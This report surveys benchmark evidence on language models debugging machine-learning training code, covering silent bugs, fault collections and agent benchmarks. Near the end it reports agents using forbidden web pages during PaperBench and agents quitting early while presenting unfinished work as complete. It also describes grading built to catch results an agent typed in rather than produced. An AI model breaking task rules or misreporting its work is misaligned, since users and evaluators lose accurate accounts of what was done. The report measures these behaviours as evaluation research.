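# How well language models debug machine-learning code they did not write: the benchmark evidence

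## Bugs in machine-learning code and the steps of diagnosing them

In machine learning, a program adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model, usually a neural network, until the model does well on a set of examples. These numbers are called weights, and adjusting them is called training. The training program is ordinary code, mostly Python, and has bugs like any other code. It is awkward to debug because a mistake often produces no error message. Training finishes, but the model is somewhat worse than it should be, or the reported score is wrong.

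Language models, which are neural networks that predict text, now write and repair a lot of code. Finding a bug that produces no error message in someone else's training program is a narrower skill, and researchers have built a series of tests for it. Understanding the results requires some knowledge of how training programs work and how they go wrong.

### One pass through a training program

A training program is a loop. A short one fits in about a dozen lines, as in Hugging Face's tutorial *Performing gradient accumulation with Accelerate*. Each iteration repeats the same stages, and a bug can occur in any of them.

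The program first loads a batch, a small group of examples with the right answers attached. For a language model, the examples are texts cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer at each position is the next token. A bug in this step gives the model the wrong data. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues) describes a program that resized images to 1024 by 1024 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which made every step much slower. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) includes a data loader that kept supplying identical prompts.

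The network then processes the batch layer by layer and outputs predictions, a step called the forward pass. Much of the code for this step rearranges large arrays of numbers, called tensors, and a tensor can have an acceptable shape even when its contents are in the wrong order. Andrej Karpathy reports in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) a fairly common mistake in which the wrong reshaping command mixes information between unrelated examples. An off-by-one error can also put the token a text model is supposed to predict into the model's input.

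Next the program compares the predictions with the right answers and summarizes the difference as one number, the loss, where lower is better. From the loss, the backward pass computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Programmers often clip gradients, which means capping the large ones. Karpathy mentions people who clipped the loss by mistake, which made training ignore the unusual examples. In PyTorch, the most common framework, new gradients are added to old ones until the program resets them, so a loop without the reset line trains on the sum of both.

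The optimizer then moves each weight in its list a small step against that weight's gradient, but the list can be out of date. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues traced one user's stalled training to this problem. The user had created the optimizer before wrapping the model to run on several GPUs. The wrapper created new weights, but the optimizer's list still contained the old ones.

The program periodically evaluates the model on data not used in training, and the evaluation code can be wrong even when the model is fine. In a forum post, *[Trainer] Evaluation loss changes with batch size*, a user measured a loss of 2.414 with one example per batch and 2.296 with sixteen, on the same data. Hsu (2025), in *How to calculate evaluation loss correctly (HF Trainer is not correct!)*, attributes this pattern to code that averaged the loss over the tokens in each batch and then averaged those averages,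 although the batches held different numbers of tokens. Data leakage, where test data is used in training and inflates the score, is a more serious evaluation error, and a later section describes a case.

### Three kinds of fault

A *silent training bug* is a fault in the training code that raises no error but produces a worse or incorrect model. Hugging Face had such a bug in 2022 while training BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. Some small layers existed as identical copies on several GPUs. A bug in the optimizer clipped the gradients of only the first copy, so the copies gradually became different. Loss and accuracy looked normal. According to Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, the developers took ten days to find the problem, and did so by luck while investigating something else.

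A *broken data pipeline* is a fault in the code that collects, cleans, converts and delivers data, which makes the delivered data wrong. Hugging Face's (2018) PyTorch version of BERT, an early language model, did not match the original's results because of a typo in the preprocessing. While fixing it, the maintainers also found a silent training bug. The starting weights were supposed to be random with a spread of 0.02, but the PyTorch command takes the mean as its first number, so the code set the mean to 0.02 and left the spread at its default of 1.

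*Numerical instability* comes from the limited precision and range of computer number formats. Rounding errors accumulate, or values become too large (overflow) or too small (underflow) for their format, until results are inaccurate, infinite or undefined (shown as NaN, "not a number"). BLOOM's developers saw the loss explode repeatedly while using the 16-bit format float16. They reduced the problem by clipping gradients and switching to bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely but covers a far wider range.

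These kinds of bugs overlap, since most data-pipeline bugs are also silent. A numerical bug is easy to notice if the run ends in NaN, but it may go unnoticed if rounding only slightly reduces accuracy.

### Why ordinary tests and stack traces miss them

When a Python program crashes, it prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress, down to the line that raised the error. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts crashes, endless hangs and memory errors, which all leave a signal that a tool can detect, with wrong gradients, which leave none.

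To catch a silent bug, a debugger needs an oracle, which is a test, reference value, score or anything else that can be used to judge whether behaviour is right or wrong. Ordinary software has plenty of oracles, since anybody can write down what a sorting function should return for 3, 1, 2, but there is no such known answer for the loss a new model should reach after 10,000 steps. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* concludes that no universal oracle can reliably catch every silent bug.

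Randomness makes bugs in training code harder to detect. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two correct runs give different results. Fixing the random seed removes most of that variation, but rounding differences remain. Splitting the same sum across several GPUs changes the last digits of the result, and the differences build up from layer to layer. Developers therefore tolerate a gap of a few per cent between two loss curves, and a bug whose effect is smaller than that can go unnoticed for a long time. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looked up the wrong word representations and took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to drift 3% from a correct one.

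The network also partly compensates for the fault, so decent performance is weak evidence that the code is correct. In Karpathy's example, a program mirrors some training images left to right to add variety, but doesn't mirror their labels. The network can learn to recognize the mirrored images and mirror its predictions for them. With the reshaping mistake, it typically learns to ignore data from other examples.

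The remaining checks are partial oracles, which catch some faults and miss others. Karpathy recommends checking that an untrained classifier starts at the loss of a uniform guess, which for ten classes is ln 10, about 2.30. A model should also be able to memorize a handful of examples perfectly, and it should do worse when every input is zero. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues check rules that must hold at every step, for instance that an optimizer step changes the weights. Jiang, Fu and colleagues compare a complicated multi-GPU program with a simple single-GPU version that they trust. The best-known silent bug of recent years would have passed most of Karpathy's checks.

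### The gradient-accumulation error of October 2024

Large batches need a lot of memory. The standard solution is gradient accumulation, in which the program splits the batch into mini-batches, runs the forward and backward pass on each in turn, adds up the gradients, and only then takes an optimizer step. With 4 mini-batches of 8 examples each, the update should be the same as for one batch of 32.

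For language models, the result differed in several of the most popular training libraries. For example, if one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, the total loss is 20 + 90 = 110 over 100 tokens, so the correct loss per token is 1.10. The libraries instead averaged the mini-batch means, which gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.50.

| | Tokens | Mean loss | Total loss | Correct weight of each token | Weight under the bug |
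|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mini-batch | 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 1/100 | 1/20 |
| Second mini-batch | 90 | 1.0 | 90 | 1/100 | 1/180 |

The last column matters more than the wrong total because it shows that each token in the short mini-batch influences the model's weights nine times as much as a token in the long one.

For two mini-batches, the error in the loss is the first one's mean loss minus the second's, multiplied by one half minus the first one's share of the tokens. Here that is (2.0 − 1.0) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.40. The error disappears when the mini-batches have equally many tokens. It also disappears when their mean losses are equal, although the gradient is then still wrong. The simple checks therefore pass, because an untrained model has about the same loss on every token, so its starting loss looks right, and a model that has memorized its examples has a loss near zero under either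 way of averaging.

A loss of 1.50 is ordinary, so nothing crashes. The gradient has the right shape and roughly the right direction, so the loss falls during training. The visible gap can also be tiny. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user with a similar mismatch in an image-captioning program had first-step losses of 4.0953 and 4.0978.

Training on the same examples twice from the same starting weights, once as a single batch and once in pieces, and comparing the results exposes the error, provided the pieces differ in length. Hugging Face's own test file had long compared the two methods, but that test passes with the bug in place because every example in its toy problem is a single number and so counts equally. The Accelerate tutorial ends with a similar demonstration that also passes with the bug in place. It uses eight numbers in four pairs,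 and both methods arrive at a weight of 2.04.

### Six steps of diagnosis

Splitting debugging into six steps is useful because a person or a model can be good at one step and poor at another. The history of this bug includes all six.

The first step, *noticing* that something is wrong, happened several times. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), the report that got the error fixed, credits one person with finding it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with finding it again in October 2024. Daniel and Michael Han, the brothers who wrote the report, run Unsloth, a library for adapting language models. Before their report, a GitHub user had also described the error to Hugging Face in *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used*, with a worked example of two texts of 11 and 101 tokens. A maintainer replied that automated tests already checked that the two ways of training agreed. After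 the thread went quiet, an automatic message marked it as stale.

*Reproducing* means making the symptom appear on demand. Daniel and Michael kept the effective batch at 16 examples and varied how many pieces they split it into. More pieces gave a higher training loss every time.

*Localizing* is naming the file, line, component or weights where the fault lies. The brothers did this mainly through one experiment, in which they removed the division by token count from the loss and all the curves coincided. Localizing can be much harder in a large system, because one wrong tensor makes everything after it wrong too. The tool that Jiang, Fu and colleagues built gives each component the same input in the suspect program as in the trusted one, so that an error in one component cannot spread to the next. To tell bugs from rounding, it first runs the trusted program twice, changing the inputs by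 about one rounding error the second time, and records how much each intermediate result changes. It then treats any larger discrepancy between the suspect and trusted programs as a possible bug.

*Explaining* the cause means showing why the fault produces the symptom and ruling out other explanations. The popular rival theory was that rounding during the additions caused the gap. More precise numbers should then have shrunk it, but researchers who tried them saw the same effect. Daniel and Michael did measure a small rounding error, but correcting the denominator cut the difference in the final weights by more than a factor of ten. Their proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss, so that short texts have the higher mean. If the two means in the example above are swapped, the faulty loss is too low, at 1.50 instead of 1.90. Their finding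 about the denominator does not depend on this proof.

*Repairing* should remove the root cause, the fault whose correction makes the symptom go away. The symptom may appear somewhere else. In this case the repair is to count the tokens in all the mini-batches and divide once. Hugging Face (2024) merged its fix on 17 October, two days after the Unsloth report. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, the library now divides by the number of prediction targets. This number excludes the first token of each text, which has no earlier token to predict it from. Repairs are often small even after a long search. Yu and colleagues found that 48% of the fixes in their collection changed ten lines or fewer.

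*Verifying* the repair is easy to skip. In *Normalize CE loss by total number of (non-padding) tokens*, a fix to torchtune, PyTorch's library for adapting language models, ebsmothers (2024) trained an 8-billion-weight model with the old code and the new code, each with and without gradient accumulation. Three of the four training curves coincided, and only the old code with accumulation differed. This is strong verification because it shows both that the fault is gone and that training without accumulation still works. Hugging Face's repair seems to have gone less smoothly at first. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, a user of a version released after the fix reported a loss that was far too large whenever accumulation was on. Similar faults keep appearing. In August 2026, *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* corrected a case in which DeepSpeed, a library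 that spreads training over many GPUs, scaled one part of the gradient but not another.

### What makes code unfamiliar

Unfamiliar code is code that the person or model debugging it did not write and has not worked on before. It is hard to debug mainly because a newcomer lacks knowledge that the author never wrote down, though length and complexity add to the difficulty.

Some of that knowledge is about what the code was meant to do. In a Hacker News thread about the Unsloth report, also titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter called the old behaviour a feature because it gave every example equal weight, whereas the fix gives every token equal weight. Daniel Han answered that training on a full batch weights tokens equally, and gradient accumulation is supposed to imitate a full batch. Han's argument is stronger, because the old code gave equal weight to every mini-batch, which weights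 examples equally only if each mini-batch holds exactly one. Still, the commenter had a point about oracles, since someone who reads the division in the code without knowing its purpose cannot tell whether it is deliberate.

The author also knows how a healthy run behaves, such as what loss it reaches by the end of the first hour. The author may know the data well too. Karpathy spends hours scanning thousands of examples before writing any model code, and has found duplicates and corrupted labels that way. The author also knows why odd-looking code was written that way. In the stale GitHub thread, the maintainers could explain at once that each model in the library computes its own loss and sees only one mini-batch at a time, and that changing this everywhere would break other people's programs. An outsider would need a long time to work that out from the source.

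The obstacles that Yu and colleagues say everyone faces are also harder for a newcomer to the code: symptoms that appear far from their causes, failures that take a lot of computing to reproduce, and faults that arise between components. A newcomer may have to run an experiment to find out which component to suspect, while the code's author can often guess.

Familiarity with the code can also mislead. The maintainers knew that a test for this exact property existed and treated that as settling the question. The user who had reported the fault did not have that reassurance and worked through the 11-token and 101-token texts by hand.

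## Collections of real faults and automatic detectors, 2019 to 2025

To test how well a person, a program or a language model debugs code, researchers need faults whose causes they already know. In the late 2010s, software engineers began collecting such faults in machine-learning code, mainly from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, which stores code and the history of its changes. These collections supplied much of the test material for the automatic detectors of the following years, and for some of the first language models applied to this kind of debugging.

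### The catalogues

Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, examined 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub bug fixes for five libraries and found 970 bugs. The most common type on Stack Overflow was the data bug (26%), in which the input is badly formatted or badly cleaned before it reaches the model. Data preparation was also the stage with the most bugs (32%), ahead of training (27%) and the choice of model (23%).

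More than 66% of the bugs crashed the program, and another 12% made it behave wrongly without raising an error. For example, one programmer tried to display a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of small images, and got a black square. The brightness values lay between 0 and 1, and converting them to whole numbers turned nearly all of them into 0.

The true share of crashes is probably lower, because people only ask about bugs they have noticed, and crashes are hard to miss. The share in the GitHub fixes also varies a lot by library. It was 92% for TensorFlow but only 16% for Torch, the discontinued predecessor of PyTorch, where wrong behaviour (42%) and poor performance (24%) were more common. Islam and colleagues conclude from statistical tests that bugs from the two sites have similar effects. But each test compared the sites across only five libraries, too few to detect anything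 but a very large difference.

Public posts also miss some kinds of fault. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, labelled 1,059 posts, bug reports and code changes, and found only 149 faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and developers gave them 226 more. They sorted the faults into 92 kinds, 27 of which came up only in the interviews. They then showed the 15 resulting categories to another 21 developers, and 13 of the categories had each been encountered by at least half of the group.

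The taxonomy has five top-level categories: model structure, tensors and inputs, training, GPU use, and API calls. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues used it to label defect4ML, a collection of 100 reproducible faults, in *Bugs in machine learning-based systems* (2023).

| Category | Faults in defect4ML | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 36 | Wrong loss function, poor learning rate, missing preprocessing |
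| Model | 29 | Wrong activation function, unsuitable network structure |
| API | 21 | Outdated or misused library calls |
| Tensors and inputs | 14 | Data in the wrong shape |
| GPU usage | 0 | |

Morovati and colleagues selected the 100 bugs in defect4ML by checking 1,777 from GitHub, of which they kept 62, and 1,296 from Stack Overflow, of which they kept 38. Most of the others lacked the data or library versions needed to run them, depended on obsolete software, or had little to do with machine learning. None of the 169 bugs published with the taxonomy passed these filters. Each entry has a faulty program, a fixed program, the exact library versions, the data and a test. For faults that lower accuracy, the test runs each program several times, usually ten, and checks whether the average falls in an expected range.

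Two features of defect4ML limit its use for studying silent bugs. Thirteen of the 36 training faults are a poor batch size, learning rate or number of epochs (passes through the training data). These are bad settings in otherwise correct code, and many different changes would improve them. Defect4ML also excludes faults in the libraries themselves, as does the taxonomy, so neither the gradient-accumulation error nor the BLOOM bug would have qualified. In a survey of 88 silent errors, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues traced only 32% to the user's own code and another 32% to frameworks. Most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers.

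### Whether the real faults are real

Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, compared five collections with the posts and code changes they came from. Of 490 faults they set aside 185, for reasons such as dead links, duplicates and questions that described no bug. Seven entries in defect4ML had a "faulty" version that was identical to the fixed one or differed only in variable names and print statements. The auditors checked the remaining 305 against four criteria, and their examples of violations show how far an entry can drift from its source:

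- The faulty code must match the source. A post about a network with 9 outputs became, in the DeepFD collection, a network with 3,557 outputs and a different loss function.
- The fix must match the source. In one post a digit classifier was only 10% accurate because the programmer had apparently rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting that line raised accuracy to 95%, but the "fix" in DeepFD also changes two activation functions and the batch size.
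- The training data must match the source. For a post about predicting the toxicity of chemicals, the makers of the DeepLocalize collection took the target values printed in the post, arranged them in eight columns and used them as the entire dataset.
- The training data must be realistic. One DeepFD program trains on 20,000 rows, each made up entirely of ones or entirely of zeros.

Only 47 of the 305 faults, or 15.4%, met all four criteria. The auditors then tried to reproduce 90 faults, waiving the two data criteria for the SFData collection, which contains only tensor-shape errors. They reproduced 49, or 54%.

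| Collection | Faults checked | Code and fix match the source | Meet all four criteria | Tried | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| defect4ML | 68 | 48 | 29 | 29 | 12 |
| SFData | 142 | 44 | 1 | 44 | 29 |
| All | 305 | 127 | 47 | 90 | 49 |

These figures come from an October 2026 revision of the audit. The better-known figures come from the first version, which counted 58 of 314 faults as realistic (18.5%) and reproduced 86 of 165 (52%). *AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026), a newer collection of 770 faults, still quotes the old figures.

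The 15.4% pass rate slightly understates the quality of the collections. Almost half the sample comes from SFData, which collects tensor-shape faults. People who ask about these faults usually post placeholder data, which makes no difference to the error. Without SFData, 46 of 163 faults pass, or 28%. The reproduction test was also strict. Where a fault lowered performance, the auditors ran both versions 20 times and required the worst fixed run to be at least as good as the best faulty run. Nine defect4ML faults failed because the fixed program was not significantly better than the faulty one. defect4ML's own tests compare averages, which is more lenient and may account for some of the disagreement.

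Still, the audit weakens results measured on these collections. Some DeepLocalize entries cut the number of epochs in the faulty program, which adds a second reason for poor accuracy. A tool that blames the short training is then correct, but may be scored as wrong against the answer key. Some DeepFD entries remove a fifth of the training data from the faulty version and restore it in the fixed one, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data. Researchers who were studying or building a particular tool or approach also made four of the five collections, which Jahangirova and colleagues see as a source of unconscious bias.

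The range of programs is narrow too. All 305 faults are in Keras or TensorFlow programs, and none are in PyTorch. Of the 90 that use well-known datasets, 52 use MNIST. Only one fault in the whole sample involves generating text. A good score here is therefore weak evidence about debugging a language model's training code.

These collections mislabel altered faults as "real". Artificial faults can still be good tests, and many later benchmarks inject them deliberately because the right answer is then known.

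### Rule-based detectors and GPT-4

Several research groups built automatic detectors for this kind of fault. DeepDiagnosis monitors a training run for a fixed list of symptoms and suggests a remedy for each. NeuraLint checks a program against 23 rules without running it. Other researchers have used the same approach to look for data leakage. DeepFD, which has the same name as its collection of faults, injects faults into working programs and trains a classifier to recognize the effects.

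*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors like these with GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, on a mix of injected and real faults. An earlier round of the comparison, *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), used nine real faults, all from DeepFD.

The main measure was recall, the share of the true faults that a tool identifies. With the one known fix as the answer key, the best older detector had an average recall of 0.31. The researchers then searched for other changes that repaired the network equally well or better, and accepted those as correct too. The best recall rose to 0.61, although the detectors' output had not changed. For faults like a poor learning rate or a badly chosen layer, the score therefore depends heavily on how many valid fixes the answer key includes.

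GPT-4 received each faulty program in a prompt and returned a numbered list of possible causes. Because the answers varied, the researchers asked ten times per fault, and they matched the lists to fault types by hand. Average recall was 0.91. The GPT models also did better than every existing repair method, with GPT-4 82% ahead of the next best. But the existing methods were weak, as trying settings at random often worked better than AutoTrainer, a tool designed for repair.

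GPT-4's recall of 0.91 probably overstates its skill at diagnosis. Recall does not penalize wrong guesses, so a long list of plausible causes scores well. Faults from Stack Overflow also have public answers, which GPT-4 may have seen in training. Most of the faults were standard mistakes in small networks that an experienced programmer would spot by reading the code. According to Jahangirova and colleagues, an earlier study by Cao and colleagues of ChatGPT repairing deep-learning programs also used the DeepFD collection.

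Even so, a general chat model with no special training for this task had outperformed the specialized detectors. Later models are stronger, and researchers now usually test them as agents that can run the program, print intermediate values and check a suspected cause before naming it. These agents can reasonably be tested on much harder faults, including ones that nobody could find by reading a single file.

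### How TrainCheck finds silent errors

TrainCheck, published in 2025 by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, is an automatic detector that uses no language model. It checks that certain rules hold at every training step. It infers these rules from programs believed to work, mostly official examples, so developers do not have to write them.

TrainCheck first records healthy runs. It wraps the functions of PyTorch and related libraries to log each call, along with changes to the model and the optimizer. Full tensors would take too much space, so it stores a hash of each one, a short code that shows whether two tensors are identical but not how much they differ.

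Next, TrainCheck generates candidate rules from five templates. One requires two values to be equal, and another requires one event to happen during another, such as a weight update during an optimizer step. The other three cover the order of function calls, their inputs and their outputs. TrainCheck then tests each candidate rule against the logs and separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails.

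Most rules hold only under certain conditions, which TrainCheck has to work out. In the BLOOM training run, the relevant rule was that two sets of weights should be equal. Most pairs fail this rule, because different layers have different values and the large layers are split across GPUs, but identical copies of the same small layer pass. TrainCheck looks for a combination of properties that all the passing pairs share and that rules out the failing pairs, and it discards the rule if it finds none. For BLOOM, it found that the passing pairs had the same name, were on different GPUs and were not marked as split. The equality rule failed 38 times for every time it held, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it.

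Finally, TrainCheck monitors the new run, logging only the data needed to check the selected rules and raising an alarm as soon as one is broken. A two-GPU run with a model of 70 million weights was enough to learn the rule for the far larger BLOOM run. When the researchers reproduced the bug, it first took effect in the second iteration, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

The researchers tested the tool on 20 real silent errors they had reproduced. It detected 18, all within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Monitors that looked for spikes, stalls and outliers in measures such as loss and accuracy detected two between them, and tools that check tensor shapes detected one. Fourteen of the errors were new, but six came from the researchers' own earlier survey of silent errors, so the test was not completely independent of the tool's design.

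The two faults TrainCheck missed involved values it does not record. In one, the program miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped early, but TrainCheck does not track ordinary Python numbers. In the other, a function corrupted the model while saving it, through local variables that TrainCheck does not log.

Numerical instability is a larger gap in what TrainCheck can detect. A hash doesn't show how much two values differ, so the tool cannot track values as they slowly grow out of range. It also can't inspect code written in languages other than Python, and it interferes with PyTorch's compiler. It would probably have missed the gradient-accumulation error too, because every function ran in the right order and the weights changed at every step, but the updates were the wrong size. Supposedly healthy examples would not have helped if they ran on the same faulty library code.

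The tool also needs examples that use the same features as the program under test. It detected 91% of the 18 errors on average when it learned from two earlier error-free runs of the same program in other configurations, and 76% when it learned from five tutorials picked at random. One error involved a special kind of layer that appeared in only 1 of the 15 DeepSpeed tutorials, so a random selection usually missed it. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours. Checking them usually slowed training by less than 2%, although one toy program took 1.6 times as long.

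The researchers measured false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs, using some to learn rules and the rest to test them. The false-alarm rate was below 2% when the tool learned from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. Even these rates can produce many false alarms, because a run may be subject to thousands of rules. In one real case, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. Twenty-six of those flagged the program for never calling a function that its model did not use. The researchers say such groups are easy to recognize and dismiss, which is plausible for people who know the tool well.

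That case is the stalled training run described earlier, in which the optimizer's list of weights was out of date. It is one of six previously unknown bugs that TrainCheck helped to find in open reports about popular libraries. Developers have fixed three of the six. The researchers still had to work out the cause after TrainCheck raised the alarm. The useful violations showed that clearing the gradients had cleared nothing, that the optimizer step had changed no weights, and that the step had done no arithmetic on them. The researchers guessed from these that the optimizer had the wrong weights, confirmed it by inspecting the optimizer's list, and then read the setup code to find out why.

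Of the six steps, TrainCheck is good at noticing and often at localizing. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues judged that its reports pinpointed the root cause in 10 of the 18 detected errors and came close in the other 8. They did not design it for diagnosis, and they still had to explain and repair the faults themselves.

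## Benchmarks of building and improving models, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 researchers began to give language models whole machine-learning projects. The model works as an agent on a computer and has a few hours to several days to deliver a trained model or a set of results. Every such project involves debugging, since code rarely works the first time. But nearly all benchmarks of this kind grade only what the agent delivers at the end, so they give only indirect evidence of how well it finds faults.

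### Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams train models on the same data and a leaderboard ranks their predictions. The agent gets the competition's description, its data and 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, and must submit a file of predictions. The grader compares the file with the human teams' results and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal under Kaggle's rules. A bronze requires a place in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams entered, and in the top 10% if 1,000 or more did. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

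In the first results, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning medals in 16.9% of attempts. It ran in AIDE, a harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and limits) written for Kaggle problems. Results depended heavily on the harness. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, both general-purpose harnesses.

Later systems do much better, although their results are hard to compare. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a system that beat every other entry on the leaderboard in 33 of the 75 competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, or six medals in seven competitions, with one run each. Its developers chose the seven from the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues rated simplest, so the rate isn't comparable with the 16.9%.

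MLE-bench never shows an agent its test score. The agent can use a tool to check whether its submission file is valid, but to estimate its accuracy it has to hold back some training data and test on that. The benchmark therefore penalizes some silent bugs in the agent's own code, such as data leakage that inflates this estimate, because they can make the agent miss a medal. However, medal results do not distinguish a leak from a weak model or a lack of time.

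With AIDE, o1-preview submitted something in 98.4% of attempts, but only 82.8% of attempts ended in a valid file. For GPT-4o, the figure was 54.9%. Agents could check a file as often as they liked with a tool that returns an error message if the file is invalid. The instructions encouraged them to use it, but they didn't always do so. Invalid files were the easiest kind of fault to deal with, because the tool detected them reliably.

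### Replicating papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, writing all the code themselves. With help from the papers' authors, the researchers split the work into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. Some requirements cover whether the code for a step looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. Before grading, a fresh machine runs the submission from the beginning, which makes it possible to distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in. The language model o3-mini then grades the submission. On submissions that people had also graded, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed passes and wrongly awarded ones, was 0.83 out of 1.

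Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main experiment, averaging 21.0%, while o1 scored 13.2%. When the researchers changed the harness so that an agent could not quit early, o1 rose to 24.4%. On three of the papers, o1 reached 26.6%, while people with or studying for a machine-learning PhD reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, taking the best of three attempts at each paper. The humans started slowly and trailed o1 for most of the first day, but o1's score hardly moved after the first hour.

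The agents seem to have been much better at writing code than at getting it to work. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the test that grades only whether the code looks correct. The submitted scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, and few of these papers' experiments could finish that quickly. An agent that writes plausible code and seldom runs the full experiment has little chance to notice a silent bug. But the low scores on the full test could have other causes, such as too little time for long training runs, and the grades don't distinguish between them.

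PaperBench also excludes unfamiliar code by design. Agents may browse the web but may not use the original authors' code. Of 646 runs, 10 used forbidden pages, and the researchers scored those zero. Starace and colleagues note that the original authors' code is often incomplete or buggy. A benchmark of repairing that code would be more relevant to this report.

### Tasks that start from something broken

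*ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) included seven debugging tasks among its 30 tasks from everyday machine-learning work. In each, the agent got a written description and a directory of files containing the problem. It could read training logs, edit the code and run it. Automated checks then determined whether the agent had succeeded, for example by running tests or measuring a saved model's performance. Agents built on ReAct, a simple harness that lets a model call tools, or on OpenHands could take at most 50 steps.

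| Debugging task | ReAct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE, GPT-4o | ReAct, GPT-4o | OpenHands, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape mismatch in the forward pass | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Shape mismatch in training | Solved | Solved | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| NaN losses | Solved | Solved | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Correct normalization for a pretrained model | Solved | Solved | Failed | Failed | Failed |
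| Problems in the model and the data loader | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Evaluation of TinyBERT, a small language model | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Debugging of a ViT, a network for images | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Shape mismatches are the easiest faults in the table, since they crash the program and the stack trace usually points to a line near the mistake. Four of the five agents solved the first of these tasks and three solved the second. A NaN loss may appear many steps after the operation that first produced the bad number. Three agents fixed that fault.

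The normalization task is probably the closest of the four solved tasks to a silent bug. Giving a pretrained network inputs on a different scale from its training data usually lowers accuracy without raising an error. Only the two agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the task. Its subject is a strong hint, though, because it reveals that the fault is in the normalization.

No agent fixed the program with problems in both its model and its data loader. OpenHands with Sonnet failed even after using about 785,000 tokens on it, almost 18 times as many as it used on the forward-pass mismatch. One possible reason for the failures is that fixing one fault may produce no visible improvement while another remains. An agent that judges each change by whether the symptom goes away would then be likely to undo correct repairs.

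Seven tasks are too few to measure a success rate. Padigela and colleagues leave variation between repeated runs to future work, so a difference of one task between two agents is not evidence that one is better. The models also date from 2024, and current ones would probably solve more. The table does show that, within this small suite, the number of agents that solved a task ranged from four out of five to none, depending on the fault.

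RE-Bench, a 2024 suite of seven open-ended research-engineering tasks by the evaluation organization METR, also has a task in which the agent must restore a language model with corrupted embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. When embeddings are wrong, the network in effect reads the wrong words. This need not cause a crash, so the sign of trouble is a loss far worse than it should be. In the TTrace example from the first section, a program looked up the wrong word representations, which had a similar but smaller effect.

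But an agent asked to restore a model knows from the start that the model is broken. Starace and colleagues point out that most RE-Bench tasks also provide a scoring function that measures progress perfectly. With such a function, an agent can retrain the damaged part and watch the score improve without working out what the corruption was. That repair would be enough if the damage happened only once, but if a bug in the program were still corrupting the embeddings, the damage would come back and the agent would have to find the code responsible.

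METR compared its agents with human experts. The agents did better at first but fell behind as both got more time. Starace and colleagues later found the same pattern with o1.

### What run logs show about agents' debugging

Final scores leave out much of what agents did, so logs are often better evidence about debugging. Chan and colleagues concluded from their logs that agents did well in competitions where a standard approach works, but had trouble debugging and recovering from missteps. Some runs ended because a command used up the machine's memory or disk space. MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. In another experiment, the researchers added a second GPU, but the agent never tried to use it in the logs they read.

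The most common complaint was that agents stopped too soon. Runs with MLAB and OpenHands sometimes ended within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for 24 hours. In PaperBench, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, either treating the work as complete or reporting that it could not solve a problem. The second reason is more serious for debugging. Daniel and Michael Han needed a series of experiments to find the gradient-accumulation error, and an agent that gives up at the first obstacle would not complete them.

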